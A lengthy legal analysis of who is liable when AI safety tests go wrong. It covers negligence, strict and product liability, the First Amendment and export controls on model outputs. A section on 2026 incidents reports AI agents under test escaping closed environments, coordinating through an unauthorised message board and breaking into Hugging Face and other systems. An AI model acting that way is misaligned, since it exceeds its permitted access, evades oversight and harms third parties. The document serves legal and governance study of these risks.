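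Any criminal liability for the evaluator would come mainly from the actions of the people who work for it. Under federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that its employees or agents commit within their role and at least partly for its benefit. If the biologist has committed no crime, the evaluator can't be liable through her. If she secretly copies the protocol to help a terrorist group, she is not acting for the evaluator, which would have a good argument that the crime is hers alone. The evaluator might still face a civil claim over its poor security.

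The biologist makes the individual decisions, so she has the most personal risk. Asking for the protocol and storing it do not meet the elements of section 842(p) or section 175. Showing it to the colleague is a new distribution, and whether it is a crime depends on what she knew about him. If he is on the project and needs to check her work, she has committed no offence. If he has told her that he wants to hurt people, she could face up to 20 years in prison under section 842(p), and her contract would not protect her. If he is a foreign person, she and her employer also have to consider export law, whatever his intentions.

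If the same work were done in London, the main legal issue would be storing the protocol. If the protocol is likely to be useful to a terrorist, the biologist would need a reasonable excuse from the moment she saved it, and a colleague who kept a copy would need his own. Both would have a strong excuse while working on the test, but would find it much harder to explain taking a copy to their next job.

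## Who is answerable if a test injures an outsider?

If someone stole the biologist's protocol and used it in an attack, the victims could sue the developer, the evaluator and the biologist for compensation, even if none of the three had committed a crime. Lawyers quoted in The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* expect civil suits over AI agents to depend mostly on negligence, and a suit over weapons information probably would too. The victims would have to prove that a defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm.

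In the United States, this question falls mainly under state law, which judges have developed case by case. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises that law in its Restatements, which courts often find persuasive but do not have to follow. No American court appears to have decided a claim over weapons information from an AI safety test, so any forecast has to draw on cases about guns, fertiliser, books and laboratories.

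### Duty of care

Under the Third Restatement of Torts, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care to the people at risk. Supplying a model without safeguards creates such a risk, so a developer would struggle to deny that it owes this duty in a state that follows the rule. Courts in some states are more reluctant to find a duty when another person's crime causes the harm. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. The court worried about the large number of possible claimants and the weak connection between a manufacturer and a particular shooting.

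The closest precedent is *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a Florida Supreme Court case about anthrax. Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, died in 2001 after inhaling anthrax sent by post. His widow sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research organisation, arguing that poor laboratory security had let someone take the material. The court held that a laboratory handling ultrahazardous materials owes the public reasonable care to keep unauthorised people from getting them. The government later settled for $2.5 million.

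An evaluator that stores a working weapons protocol resembles that laboratory. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike anthrax, which can kill as soon as it escapes, a protocol is harmless until someone with the skill to follow it obtains the materials. The Florida ruling also settled only the question of duty, so the widow would still have had to prove the rest of her case.

Under the Third Restatement, an employer also owes outsiders reasonable care if the job makes it easier for an employee to harm them. This duty would apply to an evaluator that gives a biologist access to dangerous answers, but not to the developer unless the developer recruited her itself.

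English courts rarely hold a defendant responsible for failing to prevent someone else's crime, but they make exceptions for people who control the wrongdoer. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), borstal officers went to bed instead of watching the young offenders in their charge, some of whom escaped and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the officers could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care. An evaluator in London has less control over its staff than the officers had over the offenders, but it decides what its staff can see and copy.

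### Breach and negligent entrustment

Judge Learned Hand expressed the test for breach as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant should take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Suppose a background check costs $500 and lowers by one in a million the chance of an attack that would cause $1 billion in damage. On average the check prevents $1,000 of damage, so skipping it would be careless. Weapons can do so much damage that the formula can justify expensive precautions against a very unlikely attack.

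The formula also helps the defence, because B, the burden of a precaution, includes any benefits lost by taking it. Cancelling the test would rule out a leak, but the developer would then release the model without knowing what it could do. A court is therefore unlikely to find that running the test was careless, and the parties would argue instead about whether vetting, access and storage were handled carefully.

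Documented precautions also help a defendant. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia trial court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer, in part because he had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. The court gave weight to the company's efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users. Warnings would help less in a weapons case, because the victim of an attack would have had no chance to read them.

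A claimant could also allege negligent entrustment, which under the Second Restatement means supplying a thing to someone the supplier knows or has reason to know is likely to use it in an unreasonably dangerous way. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a mother had phoned a gun shop and begged it not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter a gun, and she killed her father with it. The Missouri Supreme Court allowed the mother's entrustment claim to proceed.

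A developer that supplies an established evaluator has no comparable warning. It might have one if a reference had described a particular tester as violent, or if the evaluator had leaked material from an earlier test. Another difficulty is that the rule concerns a "chattel", a movable physical thing. A drive holding the model's weights fits that description much better than a password to the developer's servers. This may not matter much, since a claimant can plead the same facts as ordinary negligence.

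A developer is safer if it vets testers and acts on the results. Vetting may reveal a warning sign that the developer would otherwise have missed, and an injured outsider would have a strong claim if the developer ignored it. If the developer vets nobody, an entrustment claim is harder to prove because the developer knows less about its testers, but the lack of checks is itself evidence of negligence.

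### Causation and other people's crimes

The claimant must show that the attack would probably not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. This could be the hardest part of a weapons claim, because a trained biologist might have found or worked out the protocol without the model. The developer would also argue that the attacker could have used scientific papers or rival models that are open to anyone.

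The evaluator's own results could undermine that defence. The tests measure whether a model gives more help than other sources do, and if the evaluator reports that it does, the victims' lawyers will quote that finding.

The defendants would next argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. Under the Second Restatement, a third party's deliberate crime normally breaks the chain, even if the defendant's carelessness created the opportunity. It does not if the defendant should have realised that someone might take the opportunity, or if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. The Third Restatement usually leads to the same result, because it limits liability to harms that arise from the risks that made the conduct careless.

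In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued companies that had made the ammonium nitrate fertiliser used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, holding that the companies could not have foreseen the bombing and that the bombers' crime had broken the chain of causation. AI developers are in a weaker position. Farmers buy fertiliser to grow crops, whereas a developer commissions a biological weapons test because it fears that somebody will use the model to help make such weapons. The developer would struggle to argue that this misuse was unforeseeable after describing it in its own safety documents.

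The developer can still reply that it foresaw misuse by members of the public after release, not by a specialist evaluator's vetted staff. This distinction is fair if the misuse is by a dishonest employee with a clean record. It is much weaker if an outsider steals the protocol from a badly protected server, because theft is the obvious risk of poor security.

### Damage

People who fall ill in an attack, and the families of those it kills, have suffered the kind of damage that negligence law covers. Businesses that lose only income usually cannot recover it. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents from the neighbourhood, because the leak had not injured the businesses or damaged their property. The same rule would bar recovery of most of the economic cost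 of an epidemic.

The rule is also a problem for victims of computer break-ins, whose only loss may be the money they spend on investigating and rebuilding. Courts disagree on whether lost or corrupted data counts as damaged property. These victims have a better claim under the computer-intrusion statutes, which expressly cover investigation and rebuilding costs.

### Liability without carelessness

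If strict liability applied, the claimant would not have to prove a breach. Under the Third Restatement, it applies to abnormally dangerous activities, which are those that are not in common usage and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Testing an unmitigated model is uncommon, but the risk requirement is harder to meet because good vetting and storage can prevent most accidents with a text file.

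*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) supports this reading. A tank car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical near Chicago, and the owner of the rail yard wanted the manufacturer that had shipped it to pay without proof of negligence. Judge Richard Posner refused because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was an adequate remedy. He also stressed that liability without negligence depends on the danger of the activity rather than the danger of the chemical. A developer would make the same argument about sending hazardous answers to a secure evaluator.

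The victims could cite *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), in which thieves blew up an explosives storage magazine to hide their theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. The Alaska Supreme Court held the companies that stored the explosives strictly liable despite the thieves' crime. If a court classed storing weapons protocols as abnormally dangerous, even an evaluator with excellent security might have to pay for what a thief did. Most courts would probably follow Posner as long as the test produced only text. Laboratory work with a real pathogen would be a stronger case for strict liability.

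The other route is product liability, which injured bystanders can use as well as buyers. It requires a defective product and a defendant in the business of selling or otherwise distributing such products. The Restatement on products liability defines a product as tangible property, or something else distributed and used in a similar enough way. Courts have long disagreed about whether software qualifies.

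A chatbot case has made it easier to argue that an AI app is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs a service for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a federal district court in Florida refused to dismiss her main claims. It treated the app as a product where her claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

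*Garcia* concerned a finished app that the company had offered to the public. A developer that lends a prototype to an evaluator for testing can argue that it has not distributed a product commercially. The evaluator may even be working for the developer. The Restatement covers some transfers without a sale, such as free samples meant to promote a product, but a confidential test does not serve that purpose.

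Even if the model is a product, the claimant has to identify a defect. For a design defect, the Restatement generally requires a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. The obvious alternative is the ordinary model with its refusals, but that model could not have served the purpose of the test. Claims about inadequate warnings are also weak when the evaluator knowingly requested a model without safeguards. Product liability therefore applies poorly to a closed test, though it may matter a great deal once a developer releases the model.

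The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer has a defence if it did neither, so the directive probably would not cover a prototype that never left testing.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". This is why a social network is usually not liable for its users' posts. A company loses this protection if it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. When a model writes a new protocol in answer to a short question, the developer's system has produced nearly all the text, so Section 230 is a weak defence. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it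 asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case.

Many claims over testing would not involve publication. For example, a victim might complain that an evaluator failed to secure the evaluator's own server, or a website owner might complain that an agent broke into the site.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech is a more serious defence because it can also limit damages. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) is the most useful precedent for a developer. Two people picked and ate mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia that contained errors, and both needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that the ideas and expression in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's accuracy. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products,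 and suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might also be a product.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar a suit against the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. A killer had followed the book when he murdered three people, and the victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting him. For the purposes of its summary judgment motion, Paladin had conceded that it knew and intended that criminals would use the book. It later settled. Intent was central to the decision, so *Rice* would support a suit against someone who ran a fake evaluation to help a terrorist. It would help a claimant much less if they could prove only that a developer was careless.

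*Winter* and *Rice* both involved human authors. The *Garcia* court said it was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to create but gives the model no speech rights of its own, and that it probably does not protect the weights. On that view, an evaluator might claim protection for text obtained from a model, but a developer could not easily claim it for handing over a copy of the weights.

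A developer sued over a model without safeguards would have trouble defending itself as a publisher under the First Amendment. It gave a few people private access under contract so that they could measure a capability, and the claim would probably concern its choice of those people. The First Amendment argument is stronger if the evaluator publishes the hazardous output in a research report and someone uses it.

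### An employee misuses a protocol

Suppose a developer gives an evaluator remote access to a model without safeguards. One of the evaluator's employees copies a weapons protocol during the test and later uses it to poison several people. The employee is liable to the victims but is probably in prison and unable to pay, so the victims seek compensation from the developer and the evaluator.

An employer is liable for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer was careful. A secret poisoning is outside that scope. The UK Supreme Court applied a similar limit in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), where an auditor had put his colleagues' payroll data online. Morrisons had given him the data for his work, but the court held that the company was not liable because he was pursuing a personal vendetta.

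The victims would therefore have to prove that the evaluator was careless in hiring or supervising its employee. They have a good case if a basic check would have revealed threats of violence, but a much weaker one if the employee had an excellent record and the evaluator had restricted copying. Many states would let the victims collect the attacker's share of the damages from an organisation that carelessly failed to guard against that attacker, so a small evaluator could owe the whole sum.

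The developer is less directly involved in the harm. If it left vetting to a reputable evaluator, its best defence is that it chose a competent specialist and had no reason to distrust this employee. But its servers sent out the protocol, and its logs may contain the employee's repeated requests for material outside the test plan. If the developer had promised to keep no logs, it would have missed those requests. The victims would then argue that it should not have made that promise for a weapons test, and the developer would reply that the promise kept the test independent.

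### Poor security lets a protocol leak

Suppose instead that the employee is honest, but the evaluator stores the protocol on a server without proper access controls, and a stranger downloads it and carries out the same attack. The evaluator is in a worse position than in the first case, because the staff who set up the server were doing their jobs and the evaluator has to answer for their carelessness. The stranger's crime is also unlikely to break the chain of causation, since the purpose of access controls is to keep strangers out.

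The developer would argue that the evaluator was an independent contractor. Under American law, a client is not normally liable for a contractor's negligence, but it can be if it chose the contractor carelessly or if the work carried special dangers. A developer that never asked how the evaluator would store hazardous output could face a claim on either ground.

| Who hosts the model and who vets the testers | Employee misuses a protocol | Poor security lets one leak |
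|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts, evaluator vets | Mainly the evaluator; the developer if it ignored suspicious requests | Whichever organisation's system leaked |
| Developer hosts and vets | The developer shares the risk if it missed or ignored a warning sign | Whichever organisation's system leaked |
| Evaluator hosts a copy and vets | Mainly the evaluator; the developer if it chose an obviously unfit one | Mainly the evaluator; the developer if it never checked the security |
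| Tests on the developer's premises, evaluator vets | Both, because the developer controls what testers can take away | Mainly the developer |

If the evaluator holds a copy of the model, a thief could also take the model itself and use it to produce any number of protocols. The potential loss, L, would then be far larger, and a court would expect greater precautions.

The two organisations can agree on which of them ultimately pays, but their contract cannot take away an injured outsider's right to sue either one. If the test takes place on government premises, separate rules govern when people can sue the state and its contractors.

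### The test incidents of 2026

In the incidents that became public in 2026, AI agents broke into other people's computer systems during cybersecurity tests, or tried to. These incidents show how companies and officials react when a test harms an outsider. They provide little evidence about whether testers can be trusted with weapons information, because nobody in them used a weapons protocol from a test.

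The most serious incident also occurred during an internal test. In July, OpenAI was evaluating its own models with reduced safeguards when they escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), they found that more than 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI also reported that its models had accessed accounts on four other services.

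OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible, but Hugging Face did not sue. Instead, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish complete records of the agents' activity and to provide $100 million of computing power for work on cyber defence. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reported them.

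The contractor Irregular was involved in a separate group of breaches. Besides the OpenAI case, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during Irregular's tests, and Meta and Google each disclosed an incident. According to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026), Irregular attributes all of them to the same problem and told the four developers about it in late July. The developers informed the public separately, with Google last. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's cases had not noticed the intrusions, according to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), so they could not have complained until someone told them.

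The companies explained the cause differently. Meta said that Irregular had misconfigured the test. Anthropic described a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which leaves open whether Anthropic shared the fault. In August, Irregular would not say whether other clients had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure and said that nobody had set up the isolation controls as intended (Bloomberg, *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*).

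Lahav's account would help a claimant prove that Irregular breached its duty. It would also help the developers argue that they relied on a specialist contractor, although a claimant could reply that none of the four checked whether the test network was closed. That reply will be stronger in a future case, because every developer now knows that a supposedly closed test network can be open.

UK AISI has found no harm from its agents' unsanctioned actions in July, and a negligence claim requires damage. Neither compensation to an outsider nor a lawsuit by an organisation that an agent attacked has become public in any of these incidents.

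### Computer-intrusion claims

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets a victim sue for losses, including the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in. In most cases the loss must reach $5,000 within a year. A company like Hugging Face could claim such losses, but it would have to show that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. No court has decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in without a human telling it to.

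Mondaq suggests using a provision that covers recklessly causing damage, arguing that a company might have been reckless if it switched off a model's safeguards but left the model a route to the internet. But the provision still requires the access to be intentional, and recklessness is enough only for the damage. The Act also bars civil suits for negligent design of software, which is the simplest description of what went wrong.

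In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the Act in its suit against Perplexity, whose AI agents had entered private Amazon accounts on behalf of customers. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) sums up the decision in its headline as meaning that an agent cannot violate the hacking law, but "you might". The ruling gives limited guidance here because Perplexity's agents were working for human users, while the agents in the safety tests had no instruction to enter the real systems they attacked.

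Criminal charges look unlikely for the same reason. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reports that the FBI had announced no investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who build models intending to commit a crime. Prosecution would be no easier in Britain, where the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that the defendant intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised.

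California's law may be more useful to claimants. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke the state's anti-hacking law by disabling cyber safeguards and giving agents tasks they could not solve as intended. It also alleges that employees or officers caused the access with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). If LASST can prove this allegation, it will have shown the human state of mind that an agent lacks.

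LASST does not own a computer that OpenAI's agents entered, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims based on violations of other laws. Plaintiffs cannot recover damages under that law, and LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI to access computers without authorization, including through its agents. To have standing, the group must have lost money or property. It says it diverted staff and money to deal with the breach, a kind of loss that the California Supreme Court accepted in a 2023 case involving a doctors' association. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

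The complaint also relies on AB 316, a California law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the claimant still has to prove every part of the claim. In the Irregular cases, a developer could still argue that the contractor was at fault.

### The FTC and Senate inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. In October it sent the two companies civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that they cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Demands are to follow to other organisations, which could include evaluators.

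Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has said he will resist talk of AI agents having desires of their own. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports his argument that nobody would blame a tool for doing what someone told it to do. That comparison is easy to apply when a company orders the harmful act. But in Irregular's tests, people told the models to attack a simulated target and the models reached a real one, so a regulator would have to explain which instruction or omission was at fault.

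The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A break-in at another company does not automatically meet that test. Deception may be easier to prove if a developer advertised safeguards that it did not have, and the agency appears to be considering this, since it requested marketing materials. Private victims cannot sue under the FTC Act, so the inquiry could lead to orders against the companies without compensating anyone.

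Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions on 9 September, with answers due by 1 October. He asked why the company had continued testing after seeing signs of rogue behaviour, and asked it to list every incident since its founding in which agents had compromised test environments or outside systems. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) casts doubt on whether he will get full answers, because OpenAI gave House members only some of the incident logs they had requested, and did so a week late.

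In his letter, Hawley accuses OpenAI of knowing about the agents' behaviour and letting the evaluation continue. The review by METR and Redwood did not establish when OpenAI found out, but it noted that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, two months before the attack. If OpenAI's records show that staff had seen those boards and understood the danger, Hugging Face would have much stronger evidence of negligence than the break-in alone provides.

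## Can a model's answer to a tester be an illegal export?

A model's answer can be an illegal export even if nobody misuses it. The answer must contain controlled technical information and reach a foreign person, or leave the United States, without a required licence. Because of the deemed-export rule, this can happen in a test conducted entirely inside one American office. The risk is especially high in biological testing because many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign citizens, as Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel point out in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025).

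Most answers do not need a licence. To find out whether one does, an evaluator has to check whether the rules control that kind of information, whether it is already public, who will receive it, and whether a licence is required for that person's country.

### Pathogens and toxins under the EAR

The EAR include the Commerce Control List, which numbers each kind of controlled item. *Using export controls to reduce biorisk* identifies the main entries for biology as 1C351 and 1C353, which cover dangerous pathogens and their genetic material, and 1E001, which covers the related technology. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the EAR regulate proprietary information on how to produce pathogens and toxins including the Nipah virus, the 1918 strain of influenza and ricin.

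The EAR define "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, along with a few related activities such as repair. The definition does not depend on who or what wrote the information. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says that it "arguably" covers what a model writes. Khawam and colleagues at the Law Reform Institute, an American legal policy organisation, say in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that existing law clearly covers such outputs. Their reading fits the text better, and if model outputs were not covered, an engineer could avoid the licence requirement by having software write the instructions.

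Entry 1E001 covers technology for development and production but not use, and a general note to the list limits it to information peculiarly responsible for a listed item's controlled characteristics. The entry would not cover an explanation of how ricin damages cells or advice on keeping a laboratory sterile. It would cover a complete method for producing the 1918 virus, unless that method was already public. Advice on why one step of that method keeps failing is harder to classify, because it may apply equally to harmless viruses.

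If a model gives a protocol that would not work, the protocol is arguably not "necessary" for producing anything, so the EAR may not control it. But a wrong protocol may contain several correct steps, and the evaluator often has to show it to an expert to find out which. If that expert is a foreign person, any export happens before anyone knows whether the information is controlled.

Even controlled technology does not always need a licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets out what the EAR cover, an item can be "subject to the EAR" without needing a licence. Whether it needs one depends on its list entry, destination, recipient and intended use.

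### Military biological agents under the ITAR

The ITAR control "technical data", meaning information required to do things such as design, produce or operate an item on the US Munitions List. The list mostly defines its biological items by their properties, although Bloomfield and colleagues describe them as agents designed or modified for military purposes. The list covers certain pathogens, including the anthrax and plague bacteria, if they have artificial genetic changes that are likely to help them survive in the open or defeat detection, immunity or medical treatment. It also covers some pathogens and toxins that someone has physically processed to spread or last better.

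A test could therefore produce military technical data even if nobody involved has any connection with an army. A tester might start with a question about growing a natural pathogen, which falls under the EAR, and then ask how to make a vaccine fail against it. If the model's reply is specific and workable, the ITAR may control it.

The EAR do not apply to items that the State Department exclusively controls, so an evaluator must decide which regime governs an answer before looking up the licence requirement. It can ask DDTC for a formal ruling or ask BIS to classify an item under the EAR. Both procedures suit a company with a finished product better than an evaluator with several hundred new answers a day. An evaluator without time to ask will usually have to treat a doubtful answer as ITAR-controlled, because the ITAR are stricter.

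### The Law Reform Institute's trial

The Law Reform Institute tested whether publicly available models from four leading US developers already produce ITAR-controlled information. It worked with an ITAR expert who had helped DDTC decide which items fall under the regulations, and asked the models questions in several Munitions List categories. Every model produced information that would probably qualify as technical data in at least one category.

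The institute used plain queries and did not try to get around the models' safeguards, so the result probably understates what a determined user could obtain. A model without safeguards would presumably reveal even more.

The trial is weaker evidence that the information was correct, because nobody built anything from the answers. The classification also rested on one expert's judgment, and DDTC might have disagreed. Khawam and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept. They do not disclose the categories, to avoid helping people get around the ITAR, so readers cannot tell whether biological agents were among them. This matters because developers usually put strong safeguards on biological questions, so a model that freely describes a radar component might still refuse to describe a pathogen.

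### Published information

Published technology is exempt from the EAR. Under Part 734, information counts as "published" if it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it, for example in a library or on an open website. If a model repeats a method from an open journal, a tester can show the answer to anyone without an EAR licence.

The ITAR have a similar exclusion for information in the "public domain", but it depends on a list of channels, such as bookshops and public libraries. Khawam and colleagues warn that information from a website may qualify under the EAR but not under the ITAR. The ITAR also exclude general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities, which should cover many of a model's background explanations.

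The exclusions are less certain to apply when a model combines information. Suppose five papers each describe one step of a method, and the model selects the steps, puts them in order and adds a sixth that no paper contains. The sixth step is not public, so the exclusion cannot cover it. If the model had not added that step, the evaluator could argue that everything in the answer was already public. Khawam and colleagues argue, however, that turning scattered facts into structured guidance can create new controlled information. The government made a comparable argument in the *Progressive* case, but under a different law.

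Neither side's position is settled law for model outputs. The evaluator's argument is strong if a competent reader could have assembled the answer without solving any technical problem, and weak if the model solved the problem for them. But evaluators test dangerous capabilities to find out whether a model can go beyond the available sources in this way.

A public model's answers are also not automatically public, because the model writes each reply for one person rather than making it available to everyone. An evaluator testing an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement has even less basis for claiming that the output is public.

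### Fundamental research

The EAR also exclude technology that results from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. Research does not qualify if the researchers have accepted restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons.

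Contracts for pre-release testing often restrict publication. Part 734 allows a sponsor to review a paper beforehand if the only purpose is to remove proprietary information that the sponsor supplied. OpenAI goes further by requiring written approval before publication, and an evaluator that accepts this term would struggle to claim that it was free to publish.

Even without the developer's veto, an evaluator's own caution about publication could create a need for an export licence. A responsible evaluator usually publishes its scores and withholds the hazardous output. Under Part 734, technology in research results can become subject to the EAR once the researchers decide to restrict it. The scores are not controlled because they contain no instructions for producing a pathogen, but the withheld protocols may be.

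The exclusion covers research results but not controlled technology that someone supplies for the research. Expert question sets and answer keys for grading can contain such technology. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an American evaluator who sends a British employee of an AI company a test protocol that reveals ways to weaponise anthrax. Sending the protocol could be an ITAR export even if the model refuses every question.

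### Who is the exporter?

The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States who has authority to "determine and control" the sending of items out of the country. That person is easy to identify when a company posts a machine part abroad, but harder to identify in a test where the developer runs the model, an evaluator chooses the questions and a foreign expert reads the answers.

Khawam and colleagues argue that a developer that operates its own model is normally the exporter, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use, while a foreign user only receives the information. They add that the developer can still be civilly liable if a user tricks the model into answering. They limit the argument to closed-weight models, whose weights the developer does not release.

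This argument is persuasive both for an ordinary chatbot with foreign customers and for a remote test in which the developer knowingly gives a foreign expert an account on an unmitigated model. In such a test, the developer has approved the recipient, removed the safeguards and sent the answer from its own servers.

The argument is weaker if an American tester receives the answer first. Sending technology within the United States is not an export unless the recipient is a foreign person. If the American then shows the answer to a South African colleague, she makes the release, and her employer is the obvious target for enforcement. The developer may also be liable if it knew the evaluator planned to do this, because the EAR also prohibit causing or aiding a violation.

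If the evaluator runs its own copy of the model in the United States, the reasoning of Khawam and colleagues suggests that the evaluator is the exporter. The evaluator controls the accounts, the questions and the machine that sends the answers, and the developer may never learn what the model produced. The same applies to a test on government premises if the government runs the model and admits the testers.

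A foreign tester might also be responsible, even though a recipient is not an exporter. Part 734 requires authorization for any act that causes a release "to yourself or another person". A tester who uses a password to get controlled technology from a system could fit that wording, and so could a colleague who types the question for the tester. The rule is not limited to stored files, although BIS may have been thinking of people who unlock them.

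The question is harder still if UK AISI runs an American model in London and the model writes a controlled protocol. The EAR cover items of US origin anywhere in the world, but it is unclear whether an answer generated in Britain has US origin because an American company trained the model. If it does, showing the answer to a colleague from a third country could be a "deemed reexport", the equivalent of a deemed export when the release happens outside the United States. Part 734 exempts some releases to regular employees of an authorised organisation, under conditions that depend partly on the employees' nationality. Sending the model itself to London is a separate question.

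A release also requires that the foreign person actually receive the information. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026), BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. An answer on a shared drive is therefore not a deemed export merely because a foreign colleague could open it. The evaluator would still want access records showing that the colleague did not open it.

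Khawam and colleagues recommend that AI companies keep such records as part of technology control plans for their foreign employees. These plans, which universities and defence contractors already use, combine staff screening, limited access and comprehensive logs. An evaluator could adopt the same measures, but it would have to keep the logs itself if it has asked the developer not to record its questions.

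### One output, three colleagues

Suppose an American tester at an evaluator in San Francisco gets an unpublished, apparently workable method for producing a controlled pathogen. She wants to show it to three colleagues in the same office: a British citizen, a South African citizen and another British citizen who has a US green card. The evaluator's lawyers think the EAR probably apply, but a genetic change in the method might bring it under the ITAR.

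| Colleague | If the EAR apply | If the ITAR apply |
|---|---|---|
| British citizen | Deemed export to the UK; no licence for certain biological technology | Deemed export to the UK; needs DDTC authorization |
| South African citizen | Deemed export to South Africa; probably needs a BIS licence | Deemed export to South Africa; needs DDTC authorization |
| British citizen with a green card | No deemed export | No deemed export |

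The British and South African colleagues are in different positions under the EAR because the UK belongs to the Australia Group and South Africa does not. The group's 43 members coordinate controls on chemical and biological items, and Bloomfield and colleagues say that certain biological technology can go to members without a licence. Canada is also a member, so the Canadian biologist in Boston would be in the same position as the British colleague.

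The British colleague loses that advantage under the ITAR. The ITAR have some exemptions for Canada, the UK and Australia, but Bloomfield and colleagues note that these exclude controlled information about biological agents. An expert from a close ally therefore needs DDTC's authorization just as the South African does, although DDTC might grant it more readily.

The colleague with the green card is a lawful permanent resident of the United States, so she is not a foreign person under either regime. Her British passport makes no difference as long as she receives the information in the United States. If she carries it unencrypted to London on a laptop, that is an ordinary export. Part 734 makes an exception for unclassified technology secured with end-to-end encryption, but the exception does not cover opening the file in front of a British colleague who needs a licence.

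US law generally bars employers from discriminating against permanent residents because of their citizenship status, so an evaluator that hires only US citizens to avoid this analysis may break the law. It would also needlessly exclude the colleague with the green card. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims over how it checked workers' status for export compliance.

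### Dual nationality

The two regimes also treat people with several nationalities differently. Under the EAR, BIS normally looks only at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. If the South African colleague had since become a British citizen while keeping his first passport, a release to him would be an export to the UK alone. According to BIS's *Deemed exports* page, the agency can look at someone's family, professional, financial and employment ties if their status is uncertain, for example because of links to missile or nuclear work.

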